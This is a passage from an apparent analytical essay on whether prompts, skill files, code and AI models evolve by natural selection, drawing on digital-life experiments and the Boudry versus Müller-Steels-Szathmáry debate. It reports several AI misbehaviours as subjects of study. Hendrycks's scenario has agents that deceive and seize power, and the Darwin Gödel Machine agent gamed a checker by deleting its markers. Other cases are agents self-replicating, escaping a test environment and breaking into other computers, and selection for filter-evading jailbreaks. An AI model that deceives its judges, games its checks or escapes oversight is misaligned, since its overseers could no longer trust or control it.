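A separate lineage begins when someone copies the code and maintains it independently. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) studied this in World of Code, an archive of open-source projects. About 2.2 billion different file contents, or 7.4% of all those in the archive, appeared in more than one project. The study found 690,500 cases of copying in a random sample of one in a thousand recorded changes. Only 4.3% of the copied files had a traceable recorded origin.

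Independent copies miss later improvements. The PointCloudLibrary project contained code copied from zlib, a widely used compression library. Zlib's developers fixed a security flaw, but the flaw remained in PointCloudLibrary's copy for nearly nine years.

Copied skills are even less likely than copied code to keep up with their source. Seddik found that 20.9% of skill copies followed a later edit to the original, whereas He and colleagues found that 47% to 84% of copied code incorporated upstream security fixes. The comparison is rough because security fixes are more urgent than most edits.

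This is a security defect, and Seddik recommends that platforms distribute skills as references to numbered versions. But it also allows lineages to diverge, which they couldn't do if updates kept making them the same. Skills would therefore become less Darwinian if platforms took Seddik's advice.

He and colleagues didn't set out to measure how AI-written code changes copying. A programmer who can have a model write a function has less need to copy one. But a model may also give many programmers nearly the same function, which would look like copying even though none of them copied it from another.

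### Programs that copy themselves

Code can evolve by natural selection if programs do their own copying. The ecologist Thomas Ray showed this in the early 1990s with Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs compete for processor time and memory. He started with one handwritten program that copied itself, and mutations produced variants. Some became parasites that exploited other programs to reproduce, though nobody had set this as a goal.

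Avida, which followed in 1993, also starts with a handwritten ancestor. A program reserves new memory, writes a copy of itself there and splits off the copy. Avida gives extra processor time to programs that carry out calculations the experimenter has chosen to reward, so those programs can reproduce faster.

*Computational Life*, by Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), describes an experiment that began without an ancestor program. It started with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a language with ten instructions. These could move two markers, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, copy a byte from one marker to the other, or repeat steps. The simulation joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as one program, and separated the halves again. A program could write on any part of the joined text, so it could change itself or its partner. The simulation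 did not use a score to select which programs survived.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicators, which are programs that copy themselves over their partners, emerged and took over within 16,000 rounds. Without random mutation, they did so in about half of the runs. They rarely took over within the first 128 rounds, which suggests that they were seldom present at the start. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-replicators arose mostly from programs modifying themselves and each other.

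Members of the same Google team have since qualified this conclusion in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They used a test that detects a self-replicator as soon as it appears. The original system produced its first one after an average of 5 million programs. Purely random programs took 29 million, but random programs in which about half the bytes were instructions took only 450,000. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find a self-replicator, though a self-replicator needs it to spread.

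In another follow-up, self-replicators also evolved to solve mathematical tasks. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They used 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, written in the machine code of an old processor and divided into 32 groups with different tasks. A program that solved its task was more likely to run with a partner, but it still had to copy itself.

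The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for other code, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Selection later produced replicators that needed only a few bytes to copy themselves, and the number of solved tasks rose as these took over.

### What public repositories lack

Space is limited in all these simulated worlds. In *Computational Life*, every new copy overwrites something else, so one program's success leaves less room for others. GitHub, by contrast, can store another skill without deleting any. Skills with similar descriptions may compete to be used by an agent, but the agent's choice neither copies the chosen skill nor deletes the others.

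The simulated worlds also produce copies and variants automatically. On GitHub, a person or an agent has to decide to copy a file, the copy is exact, and variants come from deliberate edits. Agents already make some of these edits. In Zarzycki's census, 24.5% of recorded changes to instruction files showed a sign of AI involvement. If agents that rewrite themselves also began to exchange skills without asking anyone, public code would be more like Tierra, but storage would still be plentiful.

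| Artifact | Fidelity | New variants | Independent descendants | Success depends on its own traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill files | Very high | Many | Many, over several generations | Probably weakly |
| Instruction files | Intermediate to high | Many | Few | Unknown |
| Tool configurations | High | Limited | Unknown | Unknown |
| Code copied into a project | Very high | Many | Many | Unknown |
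| Packages installed by name | Exact | Only from the publisher | None, unless someone copies the code | Unknown |
| Programs in the simulated worlds | High, with occasional errors | Many | Many | Strongly |

Skill files are a clear but simple Darwinian population, about as Darwinian as the stock phrases in image prompts. They have far more copies and variants than frontier models and much faster turnover, and their descent is better documented than that of any shared prompt. But much of their success seems to depend on bundling and popularity, which weakens the case. A good test would compare versions of the same skill that appeared in equally popular catalogues and count how often people later copied each one.

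Code copied into other projects may rank about as high, but the study by He and colleagues measured its origins and risks, not whether better variants leave more copies. Instruction files are a marginal case because few have descendants in other projects. Tool configurations and packages installed by name are also marginal, because most of their changes happen in a single line of versions that the publisher controls.

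## Do purposeful editing and mixed descent make the process less Darwinian?

A developer who copies a skill file usually edits it for a reason, such as to swap in a programming library the project already uses. The new version may also contain paragraphs from someone else's skill, and it does nothing until a model reads it. Animals seem very different because their mutations have no purpose, nearly all their genes come from their parents, and each animal works as a whole.

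### Variation with a purpose

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less paradigmatically Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. They build on Godfrey-Smith's framework and consider this direction the most important difference between AI and a paradigm case of Darwinian evolution. Paradigm cases change mostly in small steps, whereas engineers can partly predict what a change will do, so they can make large leaps or start from scratch. Aircraft design, for example, draws on both trial and error and an understanding of aerodynamics. The argument applies equally if a self-improving AI system makes the changes.

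Boudry and Friederich concede that directed variation doesn't rule out natural selection. Lewontin's conditions require variation but don't specify its source, so a population of deliberately edited prompts can meet them. Directing variation is different from directing selection, which means choosing the versions that get copied. Boudry and Friederich think directing selection matters more.

Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, though. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* points out that anyone can define "Darwinian" broadly enough to cover a favourite case, so it is better to ask whether the label is useful. For small artifacts, it is useful if selection among versions produces a good part of the improvement, and much less useful if the people writing new versions produce nearly all of it. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural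 evolution?*, warn that selection-based models of culture tend to leave out the constructive side of transmission. Rewriting a prompt while copying it is constructive in this sense.

How much writers contribute to improvement depends on how often their changes help, and intending to help doesn't guarantee that a change will. Biologists call mutations random, meaning that a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. Suppose 100 people each try to improve a prompt by rewriting it. If 95 of the rewrites are better than the original, prompts will improve even if users choose between versions by tossing a coin. If only 5 are better, nearly all the improvement depends on users finding and copying those 5.

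Purposeful edits often fail in practice. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, a capable model wrote every change for a stated reason, yet about half of the resulting agents could no longer edit code. Many people who added "8k" to their image prompts didn't know why it worked. Boudry and Friederich compare opaque AI systems to crops. Plant breeders still use radiation to cause random mutations because the effects of most genes are hard to predict, and engineers who don't understand their AI systems may have to rely on similar trial and error. These examples weaken the objection as it applies to variation.

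### Selection, learning and search in one model

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* gives a mathematical model of how much direction speeds up evolution. It compares three processes, with natural selection at work in all of them:

- In Darwinian evolution, inherited behaviour stays fixed within each lineage, and selection changes how common each lineage is.
- In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit what they learned.
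- In agent-directed evolution, individuals also create several variants of themselves, keep the best one, and decide how many variants to try.

In the model, each individual chooses between two actions. One of them succeeds in each generation, and it is the same one for everybody. Individuals who chose it have m offspring and the others have none. If action A succeeds with probability p, and each member of a lineage chooses A with probability f, the lineage's average growth (measured in logarithms) is

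log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This is highest when f equals p. A lineage that always chose A would grow fastest until A first failed, then die out.

The worked example begins just after A's chance of success has risen permanently from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already chooses A 60% of the time, and the rest still choose it 40% of the time. Under Darwinian evolution, the population changes only as the descendants of those few take over. Under Lamarckian evolution, the others also learn, closing 10% of their remaining gap to 60% in each generation. Under agent-directed evolution, they first create variants that each close a random share of the gap, up to half, then keep the best one and learn as before.

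The table shows the average number of generations needed to reduce the shortfall in growth to a given share of its original size.

| Remaining shortfall | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 5 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.9 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the best behaviour starts out rare. If nobody had it, selection could never produce it, since the model has no mutation. But Lamarckian evolution is faster only if learning is effective. When learning closes just 1% of the gap per generation, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations to reduce the shortfall to 1%, longer than selection alone needs.

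The model supports Boudry and Friederich in one respect. When the poorly adapted lineage learns effectively, it becomes more and more like the well-adapted one, until there is little difference left for selection to act on.

Agent-directed evolution, however, also includes some sorting. In the example, a single variant closes 25% of the gap on average, while the best of five closes about 42%. The first 25 points come from aiming the changes well, and the other 17 from picking the best of the five. If a programmer tries five rewrites in private and publishes only the best one, the whole improvement counts as transmission in the Price equation. Part of it counts as selection if the four rejected rewrites are included in the population. Prompt optimizers and the Darwin Gödel Machine record their rejected versions, so this sorting is visible.

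The model also assumes that every variant moves in the right direction, so it shows what good edits can do but not how often real edits are good.

A variation on the model gives the agents a faulty evaluator. They then approach the wrong target as quickly as they would the right one, and trying more variants only gets them there sooner. Selection can still correct the mistake, because it depends on how many offspring individuals actually have, but the correction is slow if the evaluator is only slightly wrong. If the evaluator's target is 55% instead of 60%, the lineage with the right behaviour grows only about 0.5% faster per generation. By the model's formula, it would need around 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half of the population.

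Purposeful editing counts at least as heavily against calling the evolution of whole models Darwinian. A frontier developer plans each release and can't afford to train hundreds of careless variants, whereas anyone can change a prompt on a whim. Even the fine-tunes that people make from open models change in very regular directions. Laufer and colleagues found an order for the 20 most common licences such that 84% of the changes from parent to child went the same way along it. For the models' stated tasks, 95% did. If the changes were random, no order would fit much more than half of them. Undirected mutation wouldn't produce such regularity, though the regularity doesn't prove that anyone intended it, since software fills in some of these descriptions automatically.

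Purposeful editing and mixed descent therefore make both small artifacts and whole models less Darwinian, but small artifacts remain the more Darwinian of the two. The difference is smaller for prompts that a strong model rewrites, because the more often the rewrites succeed, the less it matters that people can make thousands of them.

### Borrowing from other lineages

In a paradigm case of Darwinian evolution, individuals inherit only from their parents, so their descent forms a branching tree. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is less tree-like, because companies borrow ideas from their rivals and developers share open-source work. They write that natural selection "loses traction" as the branches become knotted.

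Borrowing text from other prompts dilutes a lineage's lead, even when selection favours the best lineage in every generation. Suppose a prompt scores 10 points above average, and each new version takes 70% of its text from its parent and the rest from average prompts. If a version's lead is proportional to the share of the original text it keeps, the first copy is 7 points above average, the second 4.9 and the fifth less than 2. Borrowing can also end the competition between lineages, because a prompt loses its advantage once all its rivals have copied its best line.

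The calculation assumes that people borrow at random, but a sensible developer takes the best paragraph from each of several files, and the result may be better than any of its sources. A paragraph that people copy word for word also loses nothing, however mixed the files around it become.

Bacteria exchange genes frequently and still adapt, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. *The Population and Evolutionary Dynamics of Homologous Gene Recombination in Bacteria* explains that bacteria benefit partly because they can acquire genes that have already survived selection in another population, without waiting for the right mutations to occur in their own.

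Experiments have had mixed results on whether gene exchange speeds up adaptation. Cooper (2007), in *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, let *E. coli* bacteria exchange genes through a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that can pass between cells. Exchange sped up adaptation, and the effect was about three times as large in populations with a high mutation rate. In those populations, several useful mutations tended to arise in separate lineages, and without exchange they competed and slowed each other's spread. Maddamsetti and Lenski (2018), in *Analysis of bacterial genomes from an evolution experiment with horizontal gene transfer*, studied 12 populations that repeatedly received donor bacteria over 1,000 generations. The donors' genes increased variation but didn't speed up adaptation, and gene exchange sometimes overwhelmed selection.

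Borrowing between files probably helps when many people have found separate improvements to the same prompt, and does harm when new material arrives faster than anyone can test it. GEPA's merging step, which combines two lineages of prompts, improved results with one model and worsened them with another.

### The file or the fragment

If paragraphs move freely between files, the unit that evolves may be the paragraph rather than the file. The same question arises for genes and genomes in gut bacteria. *Gene-specific selective sweeps are pervasive across human gut microbiomes* (Wolff and Garud, 2025) reports more than 300 cases, in about 30 species, where a useful fragment of DNA had spread into otherwise distantly related strains. One fragment is involved in digesting maltodextrin, a synthetic starch now common in industrialised diets.

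In other cases one strain outcompetes its relatives and its whole genome spreads. Yu, Strachan and colleagues (2026) confirmed 124 of these sweeps in *Genome-wide sweeps create ecological units in the human gut microbiome*. In theory, they happen when a strain spreads much faster than other strains can pick up its useful gene. But Yu and colleagues found them in species whose rates of gene exchange differed about 400-fold, so frequent exchange doesn't prevent them.

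The same comparison of speeds works for files, and the answer depends on the artifact:

- For image prompts, the phrase is the better unit, because stock phrases spread far more widely than whole prompts.
- Skills mostly spread as whole files, often in large bundles.
- In instruction files, paragraphs seem to travel a little more than whole files do, though neither travels much.
- Adapters usually spread whole, because nobody can usefully cut out a few of their numbers by hand.

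A fragment also has to be large enough to work after it moves. In 1980 the biologist David Botstein proposed that phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, evolve by shuffling interchangeable modules. According to *Ongoing shuffling of protein fragments diversifies core viral functions*, a network now describes phage populations better than a tree. But some modules work only in combination, and *Co-transfer of functionally interdependent genes contributes to genome mosaicism in lambdoid phages* reports that genes that depend on each other move together. Prompts also have parts that depend on each other, such as two sentences that mention the same line limit and have to change together.

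If we treat fragments as the unit, they can become better at spreading without improving the files that contain them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* notes that when people learn from others besides their parents, a trait can spread even though it reduces the fitness of those who have it. A popular paragraph could likewise keep spreading while making the files that contain it worse.

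Mixed descent is probably a bigger problem for frontier models than for most small artifacts, because a new model may resemble its competitors more than its own predecessor. Laufer and colleagues found that, among open models, merges, which they liken to sexual reproduction, are much rarer than other kinds of descent. The recorded family trees therefore look fairly simple, but they don't show where developers borrowed data and techniques.

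If we treat fragments as the units that evolve, the units for AI models are architectures, datasets and training methods, and the whole model is still not a Darwinian unit. These fragments cost far more to test than phrases and paragraphs do.

### Whether the bundle is an individual

A working agent may combine a prompt, an adapter, a scaffold and a model, and one could argue that only the whole combination can succeed or fail. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, gives a test for when such a combination becomes an evolutionary individual. The combination itself must vary, reproduce and pass on its traits, and it isn't enough for its parts to do so separately.

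Rainey mainly asks whether humans and AI could merge into a new kind of individual. In one imagined case, society gives every child an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. A reliable rule passes on the AI, even though it is not in the child's genes, so the human and the AI together have parents and offspring.

Suppose a company builds a customer-service agent from a prompt, an adapter and a scaffold, all running on an open model. Other companies have different bundles, so there is variation. If the company copies the whole bundle for a new client, the bundle has reproduced. Heredity is harder to establish, because if the client soon replaces the model, then takes a prompt from one supplier and a scaffold from another, the client's bundle may resemble its parent no more than it resembles any other bundle.

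Whether people copy prompts separately from models affects which prompts spread. Suppose prompt P succeeds 90% of the time on model X and 50% on model Y, while prompt Q succeeds 80% of the time on both. If copies land on the models at random, 70% of them on X, then P averages 78% and does worse than Q. If people always copied a prompt and its model together, the combination of P and X would do best, at 90%. Similarly, a gene in a sexual species has to do well in many different genetic backgrounds.

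Some smaller bundles pass the test. RooCode inherited much of Cline's prompt along with the surrounding code, and each child in the Darwin Gödel Machine inherits its parent's whole scaffold, including its instructions. In both cases the prompt and scaffold reproduce as one unit, which doesn't include the host model.

It also matters how firmly the parts are tied together. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* distinguishes partners that can leave a combination from those that must stay. An adapter is nearly useless without its base model, but the model works without the adapter, and a prompt can move to a different model. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* contrasts a human body, whose cells can no longer live independently, with the people of a city, who do not reproduce as a community, and most agents are more like the city.

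Once a developer permanently merges an adapter into a model's weights, the adapter is closer to part of a body. Rainey's example of this loss of independence is the mitochondrion, which supplies a cell's energy. It descends from a free-living bacterium and has lost most of its genome.

An agent's parts may pass the test even though most complete agents fail it. Genes and viruses, for example, depend on cells and still evolve by natural selection. But relying on a host lowers the parts' rating on one of Godfrey-Smith's dimensions, because a prompt's success depends on its host model and scaffold as well as its own wording.

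Whole models have an advantage here. They also need hardware, serving software and usually a system prompt, but much more of what they do comes from their own weights. A model doesn't depend on any one prompt, whereas a prompt can become useless when a developer withdraws the model it was written for.

Rainey's test nevertheless raises a more basic problem for frontier models. Rainey describes current large language models as showing "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update them, and improvements accumulate, but the systems do not reproduce independently. If that is right, they aren't a Darwinian population, however self-sufficient they are. The description is probably too strong for models that stay in use beside their successors, and it doesn't fit open models with many separate fine-tunes. It fits a product whose developer keeps replacing one version with the next,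 but it fits a prompt that a programmer keeps overwriting just as well.

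## What selection on small artifacts favours, and who controls their copying

Selection spreads the traits of whatever leaves the most copies. A skill file may leave many copies because it works well, but also because it ranks high in a registry, installs with a one-line command or has a persuasive description. Whether evolution improves small artifacts or makes them dangerous depends on which of these reasons matters most, and on who does the copying.

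### When the worst file spreads furthest

Suppose a registry has three skill files for the same job, and careful testing would rate their usefulness at 8, 5 and 2 out of 10. The best file has a dull description and leaves 1 copy. The middling one leaves 2. The worst comes in a popular bundle and leaves 6. The Price equation, written here for raw numbers of copies, gives the change in average usefulness:

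Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wδ)/w̄.

Here z is a file's usefulness, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average number of copies (3), and δ is the change in usefulness from a file to its copy. The covariance is −5, so the selection term is −5/3, or −1.67. If the copies are exact, δ is zero and average usefulness falls from 5 to 3.33. If everyone who copies a file also improves it by 1 point, the second term is +1 and the average falls only to 4.33.

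Improving the most-copied file raises the average most. That file is also the worst, and adding 1 point to each of its 6 copies would raise the average by 0.67. Adding 1 point to the only copy of the best file would raise it by 0.11.

The same copying can make another trait more common. If the three descriptions score 2, 5 and 8 for persuasiveness, average persuasiveness rises from 5 to 6.67. Average usefulness falls only because the least useful file in the example is copied most. If usefulness were unrelated to copying, the covariance between them would be zero and only editing would change average usefulness. Nobody has measured this covariance for public skills, though what is known suggests that they spread more through popularity and bundling than through quality.

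Selection can also favour files that survive careless editing. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews a biological model in which mutations are equally likely in every direction and a population spreads out around a peak of fitness. In the long run it multiplies in each generation by

λ = f_max × (2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2),

where f_max is the height of the peak and d is the number of traits that vary. The ratio ν compares the size of the mutations with the width of the peak: it is the variance of the mutations divided by the square of the width.

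Suppose two families of prompts each vary in two traits. The first has a peak fitness of 10, but the peak is narrow (ν = 1), so most rewordings do harm and the family multiplies by only 3.8. The second has a peak fitness of 6, but the peak is broad (ν = 0.1), and the family multiplies by 4.4. The second family takes over even though its best prompt is worse. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed it. The effect should be weaker in prompts if people notice and repair harmful rewordings.

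### Selfish agents and the instructions they run on

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will favour AI agents that deceive people and take power from them, because competition may make it a dominant force in AI development and it tends to produce selfish behaviour. "Selfish" here means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it, as when a cuckoo lays its eggs in another bird's nest.

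Hendrycks describes how this could happen. Companies hand more decisions to AI agents because the agents are cheaper than people. After months without a mistake, the companies stop checking the agents' work. An agent that is willing to break a rule has more options than one that isn't, so it can always do at least as well and sometimes does better. Companies that refuse to use such agents lose to those that do, and the successful designs spread.

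An agent could spread in this way because it is useful, or because it only appears useful, for example by telling its users what they want to hear. It could also spread because people have come to depend on it, which makes it hard to switch off, or because it gains influence and resources, which make it better at almost any task.

Hendrycks writes about whole agents, but gives a change of wording as one example of variation. A careless company replaces the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Anyone could make that edit to a system prompt in seconds. If agents with the looser prompt earned more money, other companies could copy the sentence without changing their models.

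Small files fit the first half of the argument better than frontier models do, because they have more variants and more descendants. Hendrycks sets a low standard for heredity, requiring only that each version resemble the one before it. Google's steady revision of its Chrome browser meets that standard. So would a prompt that a company keeps overwriting, though overwriting leaves little for selection to act on.

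The second half of the argument fits models better, because a capable model might notice that someone is about to delete it and plan to prevent this, while a skill file can't. The most plausible version of Hendrycks's argument for small artifacts is therefore that selection could loosen the instructions a capable model follows, even if the model itself has not evolved.

Some of the four traits don't require intelligence. A file can appear useful because its description is exaggerated, and it can be hard to remove because other files refer to it.

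### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Hendrycks first argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, which deliberate breeding can also meet. He then predicts selfishness, which is typical of blind selection in the wild. Dog breeding meets the conditions but selects against selfishness, because breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding. The resulting dogs are unusually gentle with people.

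Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people decide which members reproduce, and feral if it escapes that control. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich class current AI systems as fully domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself.

Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army could breed them to be as lethal as possible, just as people have bred dogs to fight. Breeders can also make mistakes when they don't understand what they are breeding. For example, potato varieties have turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

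Competition between companies does not have to reward danger either. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries. Airlines lose customers after accidents, and security failures contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing. But the comparison with airlines is weaker for small files than for products whose failures are as public as an air crash, because a developer who installs a flawed skill may never discover the flaw.

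The question of who controls reproduction has a different answer for each kind of artifact.

| Artifact | Who decides what gets copied | What mostly guides the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | The developer | Benchmarks, customers' preferences and cost |
| Public adapters and fine-tunes | Anyone who downloads them | Visibility and the maker's name |
| Prompts in an optimizer | A program, using a test that its user chose | Test scores |
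| Scaffolds in the Darwin Gödel Machine | A program, using a benchmark that researchers chose | Test scores and the number of earlier children |
| Stock phrases in image prompts | Each user | Other people's pictures, guides and custom |
| Public skill files | Each developer, and the owners of popular catalogues | Popularity and bundling |
| Tool servers | The publisher | The publisher's plans |

Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people favour some animals without meaning to change the breed. Prompt optimization is methodical selection. The spread of public skills is closer to unconscious selection, because people make every decision to copy a skill but nobody is trying to improve the population of skills.

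If agents began to choose files for themselves, the files would no longer be domesticated. Boudry and Friederich argue that this wouldn't make the selection blind, since an intelligent system could direct its own evolution using explicit criteria. But people might not choose the same criteria.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published "Evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment and people lose control. According to the abstract, selfish replication in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

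Tierra, Ray's simulated world of competing programs, is one of the paper's main examples. According to The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, hosts evolved resistance to the first parasites, and then other programs evolved that exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs appeared later, and cheats invaded them.

The paper also argues that breeding could itself weaken human control. Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps the cow or the plant escape. AI developers select for intelligence, which could help an AI escape. This argument is about models, and a prompt has no intelligence of its own, though a better scaffold can make the agent that uses it more capable.

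*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, also argues that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that escape the control. Antibiotics, for example, select for resistant bacteria. The argument applies directly to small artifacts such as prompts. Suppose a filter removes 99% of the copies of a harmful prompt but only 50% of the copies of a reworded version, which starts as 1 in every 1,000 copies. If people copy the survivors equally often, the reworded version makes up about 5% of the copies after one round of filtering and 71% after two.

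This requires only variation that survives copying, so the prompt doesn't need to be intelligent. The rabies virus, another of the paper's examples, is also far simpler than the mammals whose behaviour it changes. Developers already put jailbreak prompts under selection pressure whenever they fix a weakness in a model.

The paper proposes controlling replication and treating model variants as genetic material. The Brighter Side explains that this would mean requiring human approval before an AI system deploys or hosts itself, recording where adapters and merges came from, and reviewing each one. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the three recommend centralised human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". A company could perhaps keep such control over weights it never publishes, but it is hard to see how anyone could have that control over the copying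 of a paragraph of text.

### Many breeders or none

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had anticipated the comparison with domestication. They wrote that copying is easy where developers share model weights and agent templates, and that many users, hobbyists and competitors do the selecting, so the process looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". This part of their case deals most directly with small artifacts.

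Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people are still doing the selecting even when there are many of them. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different preferences produced the old crop varieties and dog breeds without a central programme. Boudry calls this a decentralised multi-breeder scenario. It may even be safer, because people who want different things are less likely to breed one dominant type. Quillette published an edited version of the essay, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, in May 2026, and PNAS published a condensed version in July as a commentary titled "Domesticated, not feral".

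The answer is sound but incomplete. Farmers who saved seed from their best plants had seen those plants grow, whereas a developer who installs a bundle of forty skills may never try most of them. Differences among selectors also offer little protection unless the selectors choose independently. If a registry shows everyone the same ranking, thousands of people may copy the same few files.

Public small artifacts therefore fall between the two scenarios. People control the copying, as breeders do, but they often don't choose the traits that get selected. This is a good reason to expect misleading descriptions and neglected flaws, but a weak reason to expect files that seek power.

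Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also wrote that selection can change direction after a product leaves its maker. A company may select its model for obedience, while platforms that use the model select for holding people's attention and criminals select for the ability to attack. Boudry accepts this but still calls it breeding, because the harm comes from human intentions, as it does when a tobacco company makes cigarettes more addictive. By that reasoning, the malicious files that people planted in skill registries are the work of bad breeders rather than feral.

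The paper presents the Darwin Gödel Machine as moving gradually towards an ecosystem. Boudry classes it as breeding too, because researchers chose its benchmarks. Seeds for spiral personas are harder to classify. Some may have spread because of what they led people to believe, but a person still had to want to post each copy.

### The authors' reply

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) begin with the precautionary principle. They argue that when the possible harm is serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against it. Boudry answers that this principle ignores what people lose by going without a technology, and that it did harm when governments applied it to nuclear power and vaccines. The choice of measure matters because limits on copying text would affect nearly everyone who uses AI, whereas a ban on releasing self-replicating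 agents, which Boudry supports, would affect very few people.

The reply also argues that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, without understanding what produces it, so they could miss rare and catastrophic failures. Boudry responds that dog breeders worked this way for thousands of years. Among small artifacts, prompts are easier to inspect than adapters, because nobody can tell what an adapter will do by reading its numbers. Anyone reading a prompt could see an instruction to copy private files, but the prompt's effect on a particular model is still hard to predict without a test.

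The two sides disagree most about how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and in which they broke into other computers to do it. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but they think it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. The April paper had been more cautious. According to The Brighter Side, it described known agents as not yet able to replicate themselves fully.

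These experiments concern whole AI systems, which have to find somewhere to run. Copying a small file is much easier. An agent with permission to edit a public repository could copy a skill into it without breaking into anything, so humans could lose control over the copying of small artifacts well before they lose control over the copying of models.

By the test of domestication, escaped AI agents would be evolving ferally only if their copies inherited changes and competed over many generations. A reader of Boudry's essay cites a recent incident as evidence that AI is already going feral, in which agents running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The reader describes the agents' behaviour as a form of self-preservation and replication, but doesn't describe any copies that inherit changes and compete over generations.

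Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing freely in the wild would be dangerous. Boudry doubts that they would be catastrophic, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and security companies have held computer viruses in check for decades. But Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because they spread without varying. Security companies have mostly been competing with human programmers, so their record is weak evidence of how they would do against programs that evolve.

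Another reader, commenting on Boudry's earlier essay, points out that an escaped AI system would be feral rather than wild. Feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets, but they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. Prompts and scaffolds that escaped human control could also keep the traits people had selected, at least for a while, if those traits didn't reduce their spread.

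### A model of AI systems that design their successors

Harris puts the dispute in mathematical form with a model of recursive self-improvement, in which AI programs design the next generation of programs. A program m produces a program n with probability Q_nm, which depends only on how m works. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and this amount is the program's fitness, f.

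Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, but a program can design a successor that is nothing like itself. Harris therefore represents all possible programs as an endlessly branching tree, where lineages never return to an earlier program. The model leaves out communication between programs, and lineages can't merge or borrow from each other.

The main result is that a program's long-run success depends on its descendants more than on its own fitness. Starting from one unit of a program, the size of its lineage after s generations is the product of the lineage's average fitness in each of them:

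Z(s) = f̄₀ × f̄₁ × … × f̄ₛ₋₁.

The lineage exponent is a lineage's long-run average growth factor per generation, the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After five generations, A's lineage has size 3 and B's has size 32. Their exponents are 1 and 2, so B's lineage takes over. Selection in this model favours programs that are good at designing successors.

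Fitness can fall to zero, however carefully people set the criteria, if each program has a single successor and each successor is worse than the last. Harris proves that this can't happen if fitness has an upper limit and each program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only makes exact copies of itself. Under these conditions, average fitness approaches the highest level that any program can reach.

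Locked copies work because they preserve good programs whose other offspring are worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine's permanent archive has a similar purpose. But when fitness has a limit, locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population. Small files are easy to lock because anyone can save an exact copy, but nobody can guarantee that later users won't edit it.

Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real usefulness and one from deceiving the people who judge it. If a program can maximize both at once, selection drives both to their maximum. The result is worse when there is a trade-off, because selection can then reduce usefulness. For example, if an honest program earns 6 points for usefulness and none for deception, and a dishonest one earns 4 for each, the dishonest program wins by 8 to 6, though the honest one would win by 6 to 4 if only usefulness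 counted.

On this basis, Harris tentatively recommends selecting AI systems for reproduction by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of by human judgment. This would remove the reward for deceiving human judges, but Harris accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the test. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did this by deleting the markers an automatic checker was looking for. High average fitness also doesn't rule out disaster if a single bad program could do unlimited harm.

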